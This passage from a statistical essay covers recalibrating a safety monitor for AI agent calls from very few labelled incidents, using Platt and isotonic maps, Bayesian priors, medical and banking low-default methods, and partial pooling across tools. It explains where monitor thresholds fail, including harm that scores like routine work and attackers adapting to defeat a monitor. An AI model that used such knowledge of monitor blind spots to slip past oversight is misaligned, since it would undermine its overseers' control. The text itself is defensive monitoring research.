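A developer with real data would have had trouble detecting these differences between the maps. With a base rate of 0.22% and a perfect original model, all the maps had the same Brier score (the mean squared error against the actual outcomes) to three significant figures, even though the typical error of isotonic regression was more than four times that of Platt scaling on log-odds.

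In experiments by Poms and colleagues on rare image categories, isotonic regression beat Platt scaling with only tens of labelled images. This doesn't necessarily contradict the usual rule that Platt scaling works better with few labels, because they measured the error in their F-score estimate, not in the probabilities. They used the calibrated probabilities only to choose which images to label for that estimate, then weighted each labelled image to correct for its chance of selection. Poor calibration therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, apart from a small bias from skipping low-scoring images.

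The sampling also differed, because Poms and colleagues labelled images from the top of the classifier's ranking, where most of the positives are. In one of their data sets, each category accounts for 50 of 50,000 images, so a random batch of 100 would contain a positive only about one time in ten. With fewer than 100 labels from randomly chosen images, neither map did better than simple counting. Their result supports using isotonic regression to choose which calls to review next, but it isn't evidence that an isotonic map fitted to five incidents gives accurate probabilities.

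### Updating risk models in medicine

A hospital model that predicts deaths or complications becomes miscalibrated as patients and treatments change, and the hospital, like the developer, has to decide how much of the model to re-estimate. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) describes the main options. Recalibration changes the intercept, or the intercept and an overall slope, as in the maps above. A full refit re-estimates the coefficient of every input.

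Schnellinger and colleagues compared these options on American lung transplants. They fitted a model that predicts death within a year to data from 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, 508 of whom died. They updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each update on the next quarter's patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. In some runs, they added data from earlier quarters, which shows how the number of deaths affects each option. The table gives the calibration slope on new patients, where 1 is ideal.

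| Update | Parameters | 60 deaths | 120 deaths | 240 deaths | 480 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

With 60 deaths, the full refit made predictions that were far too extreme, and its Brier score of 0.118 was no better than the old model's. Both kinds of recalibration lowered the score to 0.113, which the full refit reached only with 480 deaths.

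Re-estimating the slope as well as the intercept made almost no difference with 60 deaths, but clearly improved the calibration slope with 120 or more. Intercept-only updates gave Brier scores that were at least as good for every amount of data.

The point at which a new slope becomes worthwhile depends on the model as well as on the number of events. From the earlier formula, the standard error of a fitted slope is 1/√(k·v), where k is the number of events and v is the variance of their scores. Refitting pays off, roughly, once this is smaller than the error δ in the old slope:

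k > 1/(v·δ²)

The transplant model ranked patients poorly. A patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a survivor only 60% of the time, which implies a score variance of about 0.2 if the scores are normally distributed. With an old slope that was off by 0.21, the formula puts the break-even point at somewhat over 100 deaths, in line with the table. The scores in the constructed example have a variance of 4, so for a slope that is off by 0.2 the formula gives about six incidents. A monitor that separates harm well therefore needs far fewer events to learn its slope than the transplant model did, and the medical results don't imply that developers must wait for 100 incidents before updating the slope. With five incidents, though, they are still near the break-even point.

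Van Calster and colleagues extend a procedure that uses significance tests to choose how to update a model. It first tests whether a full refit improves significantly on the old model. If it does, the procedure tests the refit against the intercept-only update, then against the update of intercept and slope, and stops at the first simpler option that the refit doesn't significantly beat. Schnellinger and colleagues included the two-outcome version in their comparison. With 60 deaths per quarter, it left the model unchanged in 12 of 24 quarters. In the other 12, it chose the full refit five times, more often than either kind of recalibration, although the full refit was the worst option. The procedure produced a calibration slope of 0.12.

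For a monitor with five incidents, such a test would more often make the opposite error, keeping a slope that should change. It would reject the old slope of 1 only if the fitted slope were below about 0.56 or above 1.44. If the correct slope were 0.7, as in the earlier example, the test would keep the old slope about three times in four, leaving the highest probabilities far too high.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a full refit only when every outcome category has a large number of cases. Their example is a model that predicts whether an early pregnancy that ultrasound can't locate will fail, develop in the womb or be ectopic (outside the womb). The original data included only 12 ectopic pregnancies, while the two data sets used for updating had 128 and 126. With those numbers, recalibration greatly improved the model, and the testing procedure then selected a full refit.

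They also tried a compromise between recalibration and a full refit, which re-estimates every coefficient but penalises its distance from the recalibrated value instead of from zero. This improved calibration. The equivalent for a monitor is to pull the slope towards its pre-deployment value. In the constructed example, that penalty would have left the slope at 1, whereas the medical prior centred on zero reduced it to 0.71.

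## Bayesian recalibration, and what banks learned from few defaults

A penalty that pulls the slope towards its pre-deployment value acts as a prior, a distribution that describes what the developer believes about the slope before counting any incidents. Bayesian recalibration puts a prior on both the intercept and the slope of the Platt line, then uses the incidents to update it. The result is the posterior, a distribution over possible lines that gives more weight to those that agree better with both the prior and the labelled calls.

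### Separate updates for level and slope

When harm is rare, the update splits into two calculations. Let Λ be the expected number of incidents among the labelled calls, which is the sum of the recalibrated probabilities, and let M(b) be the average of e^(b·z) over the benign scores. Under the small-probability approximation behind the hand-worked Platt fit, the probability of the observed labels is proportional to

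( Λ^k · e^(−Λ) ) × Π ( e^(b·zᵢ) / M(b) )

where the product runs over the k incidents and zᵢ are their scores. The first bracket depends only on how many incidents occurred, and the product depends only on where they scored. If the prior treats level and slope as independent, the posterior does too, so the developer can take the prior for each from a different source.

For normally distributed benign scores with variance σ², the product is a normal curve in b. Its centre is the Platt slope and its variance is 1/(k·σ²). If the prior on the slope is also normal, with mean b₀ and standard deviation τ, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

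posterior slope = ( b₀/τ² + k·σ² · fitted slope ) / ( 1/τ² + k·σ² )

In the constructed example, the five incidents have a weight of 5 × 4 = 20. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a weight of 25, so it counts for slightly more than the incidents.

### Updating the level

For the level, it is convenient to work with the ratio r of true to predicted incidents. The raw probabilities in the example predicted 140 incidents and five occurred. A gamma distribution is a common prior for a positive quantity such as r, and it combines easily with a Poisson count. If the prior has mean 1 and strength a, the posterior is another gamma distribution with mean

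(a + 5)/(a + 140)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* observed incidents and *a* predicted incidents to the data. With *a* = 1 the posterior mean is 6/141, or 0.043, and with *a* = 4 it is 9/144, or 0.063. Without a prior, the ratio is 5/140, or 0.036. In the table, the slope stays at 1 and the intercept changes to match each level.

| Prior on r | Posterior mean | 95% range | Expected incidents in 10,000 calls | Probability at score 2 |
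|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.036 | 0.012 to 0.083 | 5.0 | 17% |
| mean 1, strength 1 | 0.043 | 0.016 to 0.083 | 6.0 | 19% |
| mean 1, strength 4 | 0.063 | 0.029 to 0.109 | 8.8 | 26% |
| mean 1/20, strength 4 | 0.041 | 0.019 to 0.072 | 5.7 | 19% |

A prior with mean 1 assumes that the raw probabilities are right on average, but a developer who stocked the test set with harmful actions should expect them to be too high. At strength 4, this prior puts the chance of a ratio of 0.036 or lower at less than 2 in 100,000. When the incidents contradict a prior that badly, the prior is more likely to be wrong than the incident data. The last row instead centres the prior on a rough guess that harm is 20 times rarer in deployment. This prior has the same strength but raises the expected count by less than one incident.

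The ratio corrects the total, so the developer should use it to set the intercept rather than multiply each probability by it. Multiplying by 0.043 would turn the raw 88% at a score of 2 into 3.8%. No call's probability could exceed 4.3%, so with a 10% threshold the monitor would never block anything.

### Averaging over the posterior

A Platt fit gives one line, and people usually read the probability off it as if the line were known. The Bayesian probability is the average of the probabilities given by all the lines in the posterior.

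Suppose the best estimate is five incidents in the next 10,000 calls. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of 11 or more incidents would be 1.4%, and the chance of none would be 0.7%. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimate, with a prior that is flat on the log scale so that the mean stays at five, raises those chances to 5.9% and 3.1%. A team that plans its incident response from the best estimate alone will see very high and very low counts more often than it expects.

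For individual calls, with a flat prior on the slope as well, the values are:

| Score | Best-fitting line | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.007% | 0.009% |
| −2 | 0.37% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 17% | 18% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% |

Averaging over the possible lines moves expected harm from the middle of the range towards both ends and leaves the total at five. At a score of 2, a steeper line raises the probability by more than an equally likely flatter line lowers it, so the average is above the best fit. At a score of 4, a steeper line can raise the probability less because it cannot exceed 100%, so the average is below the best fit.

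These differences are small compared with the 95% band at a score of 2, which ran from 3% to 59%. Averaging gives the right single number to compare with a threshold, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in that number.

### Taking the slope from tests and the level from deployment

A test set with hundreds of harmful actions can constrain the slope far better than five incidents can, but only deployment provides direct evidence about the level. It therefore makes sense to build the slope prior from the test data and estimate the intercept from the incidents.

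The width of the slope prior is hard to choose. It should reflect uncertainty about how far real harm differs from test harm, which labelling more test actions does not reduce. The slope's standard error on the test data measures only how well the developer knows the slope for test harm. With 500 harmful test actions and the same score variance as in the example, that standard error would be about 0.022. A prior that narrow would have a weight of 2,000, against 20 for the five incidents, so the incidents could move the slope only 1% of the way towards their own estimate.

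In the earlier variant of the example, the five incidents score between −7 and −5, like ordinary calls. The fitted slope is zero, while the prior has a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the slope prior | Posterior slope | Probability at score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (test-set standard error) | 0.99 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| no prior | 0 | 0.05% |

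A developer can at least check whether the incidents contradict the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, slopes fitted to five incidents should scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.05) = 0.3. A fitted slope of zero is more than three standard deviations from 1, which is a clear warning that the prior may be wrong. A fitted slope of 0.7 is only one standard deviation away, so it would not give the developer reason to doubt the prior.

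If deployment harm differs in kind from test harm, the straight line may be the wrong model. Suppose half of all incidents resemble the test cases and the other half score exactly like routine work, perhaps because the agent misread an instruction and took a step that looks normal. With five incidents per 10,000 calls in total, the true probability is 0.028% at a score of −6, four times what the line with slope 1 gives, and 9% at a score of 2, about half what the line gives. The line still matches the overall incident rate, but no prior on its intercept and slope can make it fit at every score, because the true relationship is not a straight line.

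Banks divide the task in the same way. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, describes a two-phase procedure for estimating the curve that relates credit scores to default probabilities. The first phase estimates the curve's shape from an old sample, whose share of defaults need not match the current one. The second shifts the curve to match a separately estimated overall default rate. Like the base-rate correction of Saerens and colleagues, the procedure assumes that scores are still distributed as before within each group, defaulters and non-defaulters. Tasche considers this reasonable if the old sample is fairly recent, a condition that a staged test set doesn't obviously meet.

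### Banks with few or no defaults

Banks have faced a similar shortage of events for decades. Under Basel II, a set of international capital rules, a bank that uses its own risk models must assign each borrower a probability of default, usually over one year. Loans to governments, other banks and large specialised projects may go years without a default, but an estimate of zero would imply that they carry no risk. The rules therefore require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, which grows with the likely error.

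Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using an upper confidence bound as the estimate. The bound at confidence level γ is the highest default probability under which a count as low as the observed one would still have a chance of at least 1 − γ. With no defaults among n independent borrowers, this gives

p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

They combined this with what they call the most prudent estimation principle. Suppose a bank rates its borrowers A, B or C, with A the safest, and trusts that order. Grade A's default probability can't be higher than that of B or C, so the worst case for A is that all three are equal. The bank can then count all its borrowers as evidence about A. For B it counts only the borrowers in B and C, and for C only those in C.

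| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers counted | 75% bound, no defaults | 75% bound, two defaults in B and one in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.17% | 0.65% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.20% | 0.73% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.46% | 0.90% |

Even with no defaults, grade A would have a bound of 1.38% on its own because it has only 100 borrowers. Counting the riskier grades as well lowers the bound to 0.17% if none of their borrowers default either.

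The method can give a positive bound to the 69% of calls in the constructed example that isotonic regression assigned a probability of zero. Those 6,911 calls contained no incidents, so the 75% upper bound on their incident rate is 0.020%, or about 1.4 incidents. Counting the higher-scoring calls too would raise the bound to 0.074%, because they contain all five incidents. Pooling with riskier groups can lower the bound for a small safe group, but not for one that already makes up most of the traffic.

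### Upper bounds and posterior means

The estimate depends heavily on the confidence level a bank chooses, and statistical theory doesn't determine which level is right. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) works through a portfolio with one default among 1,000 borrowers. The observed rate is 0.1%, and the upper bound is 0.47% at 95% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.17% at 50%.

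Tasche showed that, for independent defaults, these bounds are also percentiles of a Bayesian posterior. If the prior on the default probability p has density proportional to 1/(1 − p), then after k defaults among n borrowers the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Its 95th percentile is exactly the 95% upper confidence bound. The prior gives more weight to high default rates, but it is almost flat at the small rates that matter here, with its density rising by only about 1% between p = 0 and p = 1%.

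A bank that picks a confidence level is thus picking a percentile of a posterior. Tasche suggests using the posterior mean instead, which involves no such choice. Under a uniform prior the mean is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

For one default among 1,000 borrowers, this estimate is about 0.20%, between the 50% and 75% bounds. The prior with density 1/(1 − p) gives almost the same value.

The identity also applies to the monitor. For a count of five, the exact upper limit of 11.67 incidents is the 97.5th percentile of the posterior under a uniform prior on the rate. The posterior mean for five incidents in 10,000 calls is 6/10,002, which equals the average in Firth's enlarged data because both methods add one incident to the record.

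A uniform prior influences the estimate much more when the group is small. *Predicting credit default probabilities using Bayesian Statistics and Monte-Carlo Simulations* (Joseph, 2021) applies one to each grade of S&P's corporate ratings and keeps only simulated default rates that rise as the grades get worse. In 2017, only ten firms in the data had the top rating, and none defaulted. The uniform prior alone would give them a default probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. With the ordering constraint, the estimate falls to about 0.05%, because the larger grades just below also had no defaults. Joseph's 90% interval of 0.04% to 0.05% comes from repeating the simulation on the same data, so it reflects simulation noise and not the uncertainty from having only ten firms.

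### Are the bounds too conservative?

Critics of the upper-bound method, including the economist N. M. Kiefer, objected that its estimates are too high. The three-grade example supports this objection. If no one defaults, the 75% bounds for the separate grades add up to about 2.3 expected defaults, while a 75% bound for the whole portfolio gives only 1.4, because the margins of caution in the separate bounds add up. Pluto and Tasche offer a variant that scales the grade estimates down to match an overall default rate.

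Kiefer instead proposes a prior that experts supply from their knowledge of the portfolio. Tasche points out that this removes the choice of a confidence level but introduces the experts' subjective judgement. In response to the criticism that the upper bounds are too conservative, Tasche proposes the posterior mean under a uniform prior, which he considers reasonably cautious. Banks kept using the upper bounds despite the criticism. Tasche suggests that regulation may have encouraged this, since UK rules in 2011 required firms to base such estimates on the upper end of a confidence interval.

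The objection is stronger for a monitor than for a bank. A bank sets aside capital against the estimate, so an overestimate costs money but an underestimate may leave it short in a crisis. A developer who uses the cost rule has already included the greater harm of a miss in the threshold, so adding an upper bound counts the same caution twice. In the example, the one-sided 95% bound on the level is 10.5 incidents instead of five. At a 1% threshold, using that bound would raise blocked benign calls from about 60 to about 165. The posterior mean is the better number to compare with a cost-based threshold. An upper bound makes more sense for other decisions, such as whether a deployment is safe enough to continue.

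### When events are not independent

Borrowers tend to default together, because a recession hurts many of them at once. In the model behind the Basel rules, borrower i defaults if

√ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · ξᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

where S is a shared factor such as the state of the economy, ξᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, p is the long-run default probability and ρ, the asset correlation, sets how much the shared factor matters. A low count may then mean that p is low or that S happened to be favourable, and a single year can't separate the two.

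Tasche recalculated the estimates for one default among 1,000 borrowers, using correlations from the middle and the top of Basel II's range for companies.

| Estimate | Independent | ρ = 0.18 | ρ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% upper bound | 0.17% | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| 75% upper bound | 0.27% | 0.94% | 1.34% |
| 90% upper bound | 0.39% | 1.94% | 2.91% |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.20% | 1.70% | 2.72% |

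At ρ = 0.18 the posterior mean is 1.70%, which is 17 times the observed rate. The prior also matters more, because correlated borrowers provide less information. Limiting the uniform prior to rates below 1% lowers the posterior mean to 0.47%. Doubling the number of borrowers to 2,000, still with one default, halves the posterior mean if defaults are independent, but only lowers it to 1.17% at ρ = 0.18.

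The correlation can't be estimated reliably from so few defaults either. Tasche spread 1,000 borrower-years with one default over eight years and estimated ρ from the data. The estimate was zero, which gave the same results as assuming independence. A developer with five incidents is in much the same position and has to assume how dependent they are.

Observing more years helps because each one brings a new value of the shared factor. Tasche's table of companies that Moody's rated investment grade records 54 defaults in 53,630 company-years from 1990 to 2010, a rate of 0.10%. Three years account for 39 of the defaults, and 11 years have none. A bank that had seen only 1992 to 1997, which had no defaults in 11,876 company-years, and treated defaults as independent would have calculated a 95% upper bound of 0.025% on the default rate, a quarter of the rate over the full period.

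For agents, the shared factor could be a new model version, a faulty tool or a wave of similar attacks. Ten thousand calls from one week may contain only one draw of that factor. Dividing both the observed and the predicted count by the average number of incidents per cluster is a rough way to allow for clusters in the gamma update. If the five incidents came from two sessions, the counts become 2 and 56. The posterior mean for a prior with mean 1 and strength 1 rises from 0.043 to 3/57, or 0.053, and its 95% range widens to between 0.011 and 0.127. This adjustment doesn't account for a shared factor that stayed the same throughout the record.

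### A whole curve from two numbers

Borrowers differ in risk, so a bank can't set each one's default probability from the overall default rate alone. In *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration*, Tasche (2012) determines the whole curve relating scores to default probabilities from the overall rate and one measure of how well the scores rank borrowers. Tasche uses the accuracy ratio, which equals 2·AUC − 1. A monitor can use the AUC itself, which is the probability that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen benign call.

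If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the curve is a Platt line with slope

b = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) / σ

and the overall rate then determines the intercept. The monitor in the example has an AUC of 92% and a σ of 2, which gives a slope of 1. For scores that aren't normal, Tasche replaces each score with its rank among the surviving borrowers, converted to a normal scale, and then solves numerically for the two parameters that reproduce the target rate and accuracy ratio. This suits a monitor, since there are thousands of benign calls to rank against. A call that outscores all of them still needs special treatment, because its rank would be 100% and the formula would make harm certain.

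The top of the curve is very sensitive to the AUC. With five expected incidents per 10,000 calls and the example's benign scores:

| AUC | Slope | Probability at score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.73 | 6% |
| 92% | 1.00 | 17% |
| 98% | 1.45 | 45% |

Five events are too few to choose between these rows. In the example, a simple 95% interval for the AUC starts at about 80% and ends above 100%. Tasche tested such intervals by simulation, with 250 survivors and between five and 50 defaulters. With 15 or fewer defaulters, bootstrap intervals contained the true AUC much less often than they should. Intervals based on a normal approximation did better but were still unreliable with five defaulters. In one run, all five defaulters happened to have poor ratings, and the intervals started at 90% or higher although the true AUC was 71%.

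A bank therefore has to take its estimate of ranking power from a larger or older sample, as a developer would from the test set. Tasche tested how well this works on S&P's corporate ratings. In 2009, 234 of 5,860 companies defaulted, and the ratings had an accuracy ratio of 82.7%, which corresponds to an AUC of 91%, about the same as the example monitor's. He recalibrated the 2009 curve to the lower default rates of 2010 and 2011 in four ways and gave each method the true overall rate for the new year. Even with that rate and hundreds of defaults to learn from, the highest probabilities were the hardest to get right. In the riskiest grade, 22% of companies defaulted in 2010, but the four forecasts ranged from 13% to 16%. The grade contained 220 companies, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2011 the forecasts were again too low, at 10% to 13% against 16%, though that difference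 could be random.

One of the four methods multiplies every probability by the same factor. Tasche considers it theoretically questionable because it carries the old base rate into the new curve. Another multiplies the odds, which is the same as the intercept-only update. Over 26 yearly forecasts with Moody's data, the intercept-only update had the best average rank, 2.76 on a scale where 4 is best. Multiplying probabilities was close behind at 2.61, and keeping the accuracy ratio constant came last at 2.05. Ranking power varied and tended to be lower in years with more defaults. This is a problem for anyone who takes the slope from one setting and the level from another, since the two may change together.

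Tasche also tried to forecast the overall default rate from changes in the mix of ratings, without using any new defaults. The forecasts for 2010 ranged from 4.3% to 5.4%, but the actual rate was 1.1%. Like the artificial-data experiment by Saerens and colleagues, this suggests that a developer shouldn't expect unlabelled scores to replace labelled incidents.

Different curves can match the same overall rate. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) compares eight recalibration methods on a constructed example in which the base rate rises from 1% to 5% and the distribution of scores also changes. A version of the intercept-only update reached the 5% target, but its probabilities implied an AUC of 93%, compared with the classifier's original 80%. The methods that also matched the original AUC gave flatter curves.

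The same could happen to a monitor when an agent moves to more varied work. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores in each class grows from 2 to 3. Keeping the slope at 1 would imply an AUC of 98%. If the monitor ranks calls no better than before, the slope should fall to 0.67. A developer can detect the wider spread from unlabelled traffic, but needs labelled incidents to check whether the monitor ranks calls as well as before.

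### From borrowers to agent calls

Some of the banks' methods depend on features of lending that agent deployments lack. A default appears in the bank's own books, whereas a harmful action becomes an incident only if a reviewer recognises it. If the reviewer finds 80% of harmful actions, the true rate is 1.25 times the estimate, and a confidence bound on the observed count doesn't account for the missed actions. The developer has to allow for them separately, for instance by having a second reviewer relabel a sample.

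Banks can also wait for more defaults. Basel II requires at least five years of default data, ideally covering a full economic cycle. An AI developer may replace the model, its tools or its instructions several times in one year, so there may be no stable long-run rate to estimate. An attacker may also change their behaviour to defeat a monitor, which borrowers don't usually do with a credit score.

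Banking's methods for portfolios with no defaults apply most directly to AI deployment. Suppose an agent starts using a new tool and the first 1,000 calls contain no incidents. The observed incident rate is zero, but its upper bound is 0.14% at 75% confidence and 0.30% at 95%, and the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.10%. The developer would need about 30,000 independent calls to that tool without an incident to bring the 95% bound down to 0.01%.

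## Pooling incidents across tools and tasks

Most agents use several tools, and a monitor may be better calibrated for some of them than for others. A single recalibration map for all the tools hides those differences. But five incidents are barely enough to fit one map, and splitting them among three tools leaves at least one tool with one incident or none.

A developer can fit a separate map to each tool's calls (no pooling) or one map to all the calls (complete pooling). A third option, partial pooling, is to estimate a map for each tool but shrink it towards a shared one, with more shrinkage for tools that have less data.

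Complete pooling can give probabilities that are right on average but wrong for every tool. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a question-answering system that states 80% confidence in each of four answers. The true chances of being correct are 60% and 70% for two answers on one topic, and 90% and 100% for two answers on another. The average is 80%, so the system is calibrated overall, but its answers are correct 65% of the time on the first topic and 95% of the time on the second. A monitor could likewise be calibrated across all calls while giving probabilities that are too low for shell commands and too high for database queries.

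### A separate line for each tool

In a hierarchical model, each tool has its own Platt line, and these lines vary around a shared one:

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = (a + cⱼ) + (b + dⱼ)·z

cⱼ ~ Normal(0, t_a²)
dⱼ ~ Normal(0, t_b²)

Here j is the tool, a and b are the shared intercept and slope, and cⱼ and dⱼ are the tool's departures from them. The standard deviations t_a and t_b describe how much the tools really differ. If both are zero, all tools share one line, which is called complete pooling. As they grow without limit, the shared line stops influencing the individual ones, which is called no pooling. Manggala and colleagues use the same equation, with groups of similar questions in place of tools and the system's stated confidence in place of z.

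For either parameter, the partially pooled estimate is approximately a weighted average:

estimate = w · (tool's own estimate) + (1 − w) · (shared estimate)

w = t² / (t² + V)

In the weight, t² is the variance between tools and V is the squared standard error of the tool's own estimate. A tool with many incidents has a small V and a weight close to 1. If a tool has no incidents, V is infinite and its estimate is the shared value. The arithmetic is the same as for a single monitor with a normal prior, except that the centre and width of the prior come from the other tools.

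Suppose that four of the five incidents in the constructed example came from shell commands, and the fifth, which scored 1, came from an email. The agent also queries a database, with no incidents so far. The variance of a slope fitted to k incidents is 1/(k·v), or 1/(4k) when the scores have a variance of 4. If the true slopes of different tools have a standard deviation of 0.2 around a shared slope of 1, and benign scores look the same for every tool, the estimates are:

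| Tool | Incidents | Own slope | Weight on own slope | Partially pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 4 | 0.81 | 39% | 0.93 |
| Email | 1 | 1.75 | 14% | 1.10 |
| Database | 0 | none | 0 | 1.00 |

A separate fit for email would have a steep slope of 1.75, based on one call. Partial pooling moves it most of the way back to 1. The database gets the shared slope, and so would a tool the agent has never used. But the uncertainty for an unused tool has to include the variance between tools as well as the uncertainty in the shared line.

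An agent's calls also belong to tasks, such as fixing a bug or answering a customer. The model can include both tools and tasks by adding a departure for each:

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = a + c_tool + e_task + b·z

Pooling can separate the effect of a tool from that of a task only if the same tools appear in different tasks. Suppose all four shell incidents happened during server maintenance, and the agent rarely runs shell commands in any other task. The incidents then suggest that shell commands during maintenance are unusually risky, but they don't show whether the tool or the task is responsible. The model divides the excess log-odds between the two in proportion to their prior variances, so with equal variances each gets half. If the agent later starts sending emails during maintenance, the model adds the task's half to their log-odds of harm, even though none of these emails has caused an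 incident.

### Five incidents over three tools

The level is easier to calculate by hand than the slope. Suppose the probabilities from the shared map add up to two expected incidents for shell commands, one for emails and two for database queries, and the reviewer finds four, one and none, respectively. The ratio of observed to expected incidents is then 2 for shell commands, 1 for emails and 0 for database queries.

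With no pooling, the developer would double the odds of harm for every shell command and give every database query a probability of zero. Partial pooling can instead give each tool the gamma update introduced for a single monitor. With a prior of mean 1 and strength s, a tool with O observed and E expected incidents gets a ratio of (s + O)/(s + E).

| Tool | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 20 |
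|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| Email | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Database | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

These values follow the same weighting formula. The gamma prior has a variance of 1/s, and a tool's raw ratio has a variance of about 1/E if the shared map is right, so the weight t²/(t² + V) becomes E/(E + s). With a strength of s = 4, the weight for shell is 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3, so its estimate moves a third of the way from 1 to 2.

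The strength is an assumption about how similar the tools are. A strength of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 in the tools' true ratios, a strength of 4 to 0.5, and a strength of 20 to 0.22. The choice can change whether a call is blocked. Under the shared map, a call with a score of 2 has a 17% probability of harm. If the call is a database query, adjusting the intercept for its tool lowers this to 6% at strength 1, 12% at strength 4 and 16% at strength 20. A developer with a 10% threshold would let the query run at strength 1 but block it at strengths 4 and 20.

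Five incidents are too few to choose between these strengths. For a gamma prior, the probability of a tool's count has a closed form, the negative binomial distribution:

P(O) = Γ(s + O) / ( Γ(s)·O! ) × ( s/(s + E) )^s × ( E/(s + E) )^O

Multiplying the three tools' probabilities gives the probability of seeing exactly four, one and no incidents. It is 0.55% at strengths 1 and 4, 0.48% at strength 20, and 0.45% under complete pooling, where the three true ratios are identical. The best-fitting strength, about 2, gives only 0.58%. With 50 incidents in the same proportions, the counts would be nearly 100,000 times as probable at strength 1 as at strength 20.

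The imbalance between the shell and the database could easily be due to chance. If all three ratios were equal, each incident would have a 40% chance of coming from the shell and a 40% chance of coming from the database. One of those two tools would then have at least four of the five incidents about 17% of the time. If the four shell incidents all came from one confused session, the evidence for a difference between tools would be even weaker.

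Software that estimates the strength from the data will still return a number. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses a standard method for this. It takes the variance of the raw estimates across groups, subtracts the average variance expected from sampling alone, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Here the raw ratios 2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 1, and the sampling variances of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 average 0.67. The difference is 0.33, which corresponds to a strength of 3. Moving one incident changes the answer completely:

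| Incidents (shell, email, database) | Estimated variance between tools | Strength | Ratio for shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0 | infinite | 1.0 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 1.42 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

A developer can average over several strengths instead of choosing one, weighting each by how probable it makes the observed counts. With strengths of 1, 4 and 20 equally likely beforehand, the averages are 1.38 for shell and 0.62 for the database. The three weights stay close to a third each, so the result depends mainly on which strengths the developer included, but averaging still avoids committing fully to a bad one. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested ways of using priors of unknown quality in small regressions. An all-or-nothing rule for accepting priors accepted a harmful one, while a mixture weighted by the evidence was safer.

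All of these estimates also assume that five is the right total. The overall level is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction, and this adds to the uncertainty about how the tools differ.

### Partial pooling with many groups

Raj's experiment has far more groups than a monitor has tools. It uses PRISM, a public data set in which people rated language-model replies from 0 to 100. Some people use the whole scale and others only part of it, so the same reply can get very different scores. Raj trained one reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then fitted a straight line from its output to each person's ratings. Each of the 1,394 raters had between six and 144 ratings. The table gives the typical error on ratings Raj held back from the fit.

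| Fit | Typical error (points out of 100) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling: one line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| No pooling: a separate line per rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Giving each rater a separate line accounts for most of the improvement, and shrinkage adds a smaller gain. Shrinkage matters more when raters have few ratings. Without it, separate lines took about 20 ratings per rater to match the single shared line, while partially pooled lines beat it from five. At around three ratings, partial pooling was worse than the shared line, so Raj recommends keeping the shared line until a rater has at least five.

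Nearly all of the gain came from adjusting each rater's intercept, which reduced the error by 7.5% on its own. Adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. This pattern didn't hold in a second data set, where people rated how harmful something was. Adjusting both parameters there reduced the error by 9.7%, but adjusting either one alone gave worse predictions than the shared line. Together, the results don't clearly favour starting with separate intercepts for a monitor's tools.

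The threshold of five ratings doesn't mean that five labelled calls, or even five incidents, are enough for a tool, because a rating from 0 to 100 carries much more information than a yes-or-no label. Raj also had 1,394 raters for estimating the variance between people. In a simulation modelled on PRISM, having to estimate that variance raised the squared error of the slopes by only about 0.2%. Three tools are too few to estimate the variance between tools that precisely.

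Raj also derived a formula that predicts the gain from partial pooling using a small pilot sample. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four data sets with continuous ratings. On a fifth, where people gave ordered preferences, it predicted a gain of 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to the formula's assumption that errors are normally distributed. Harm labels also violate that assumption, which is a reason to use the logistic or gamma model for a monitor.

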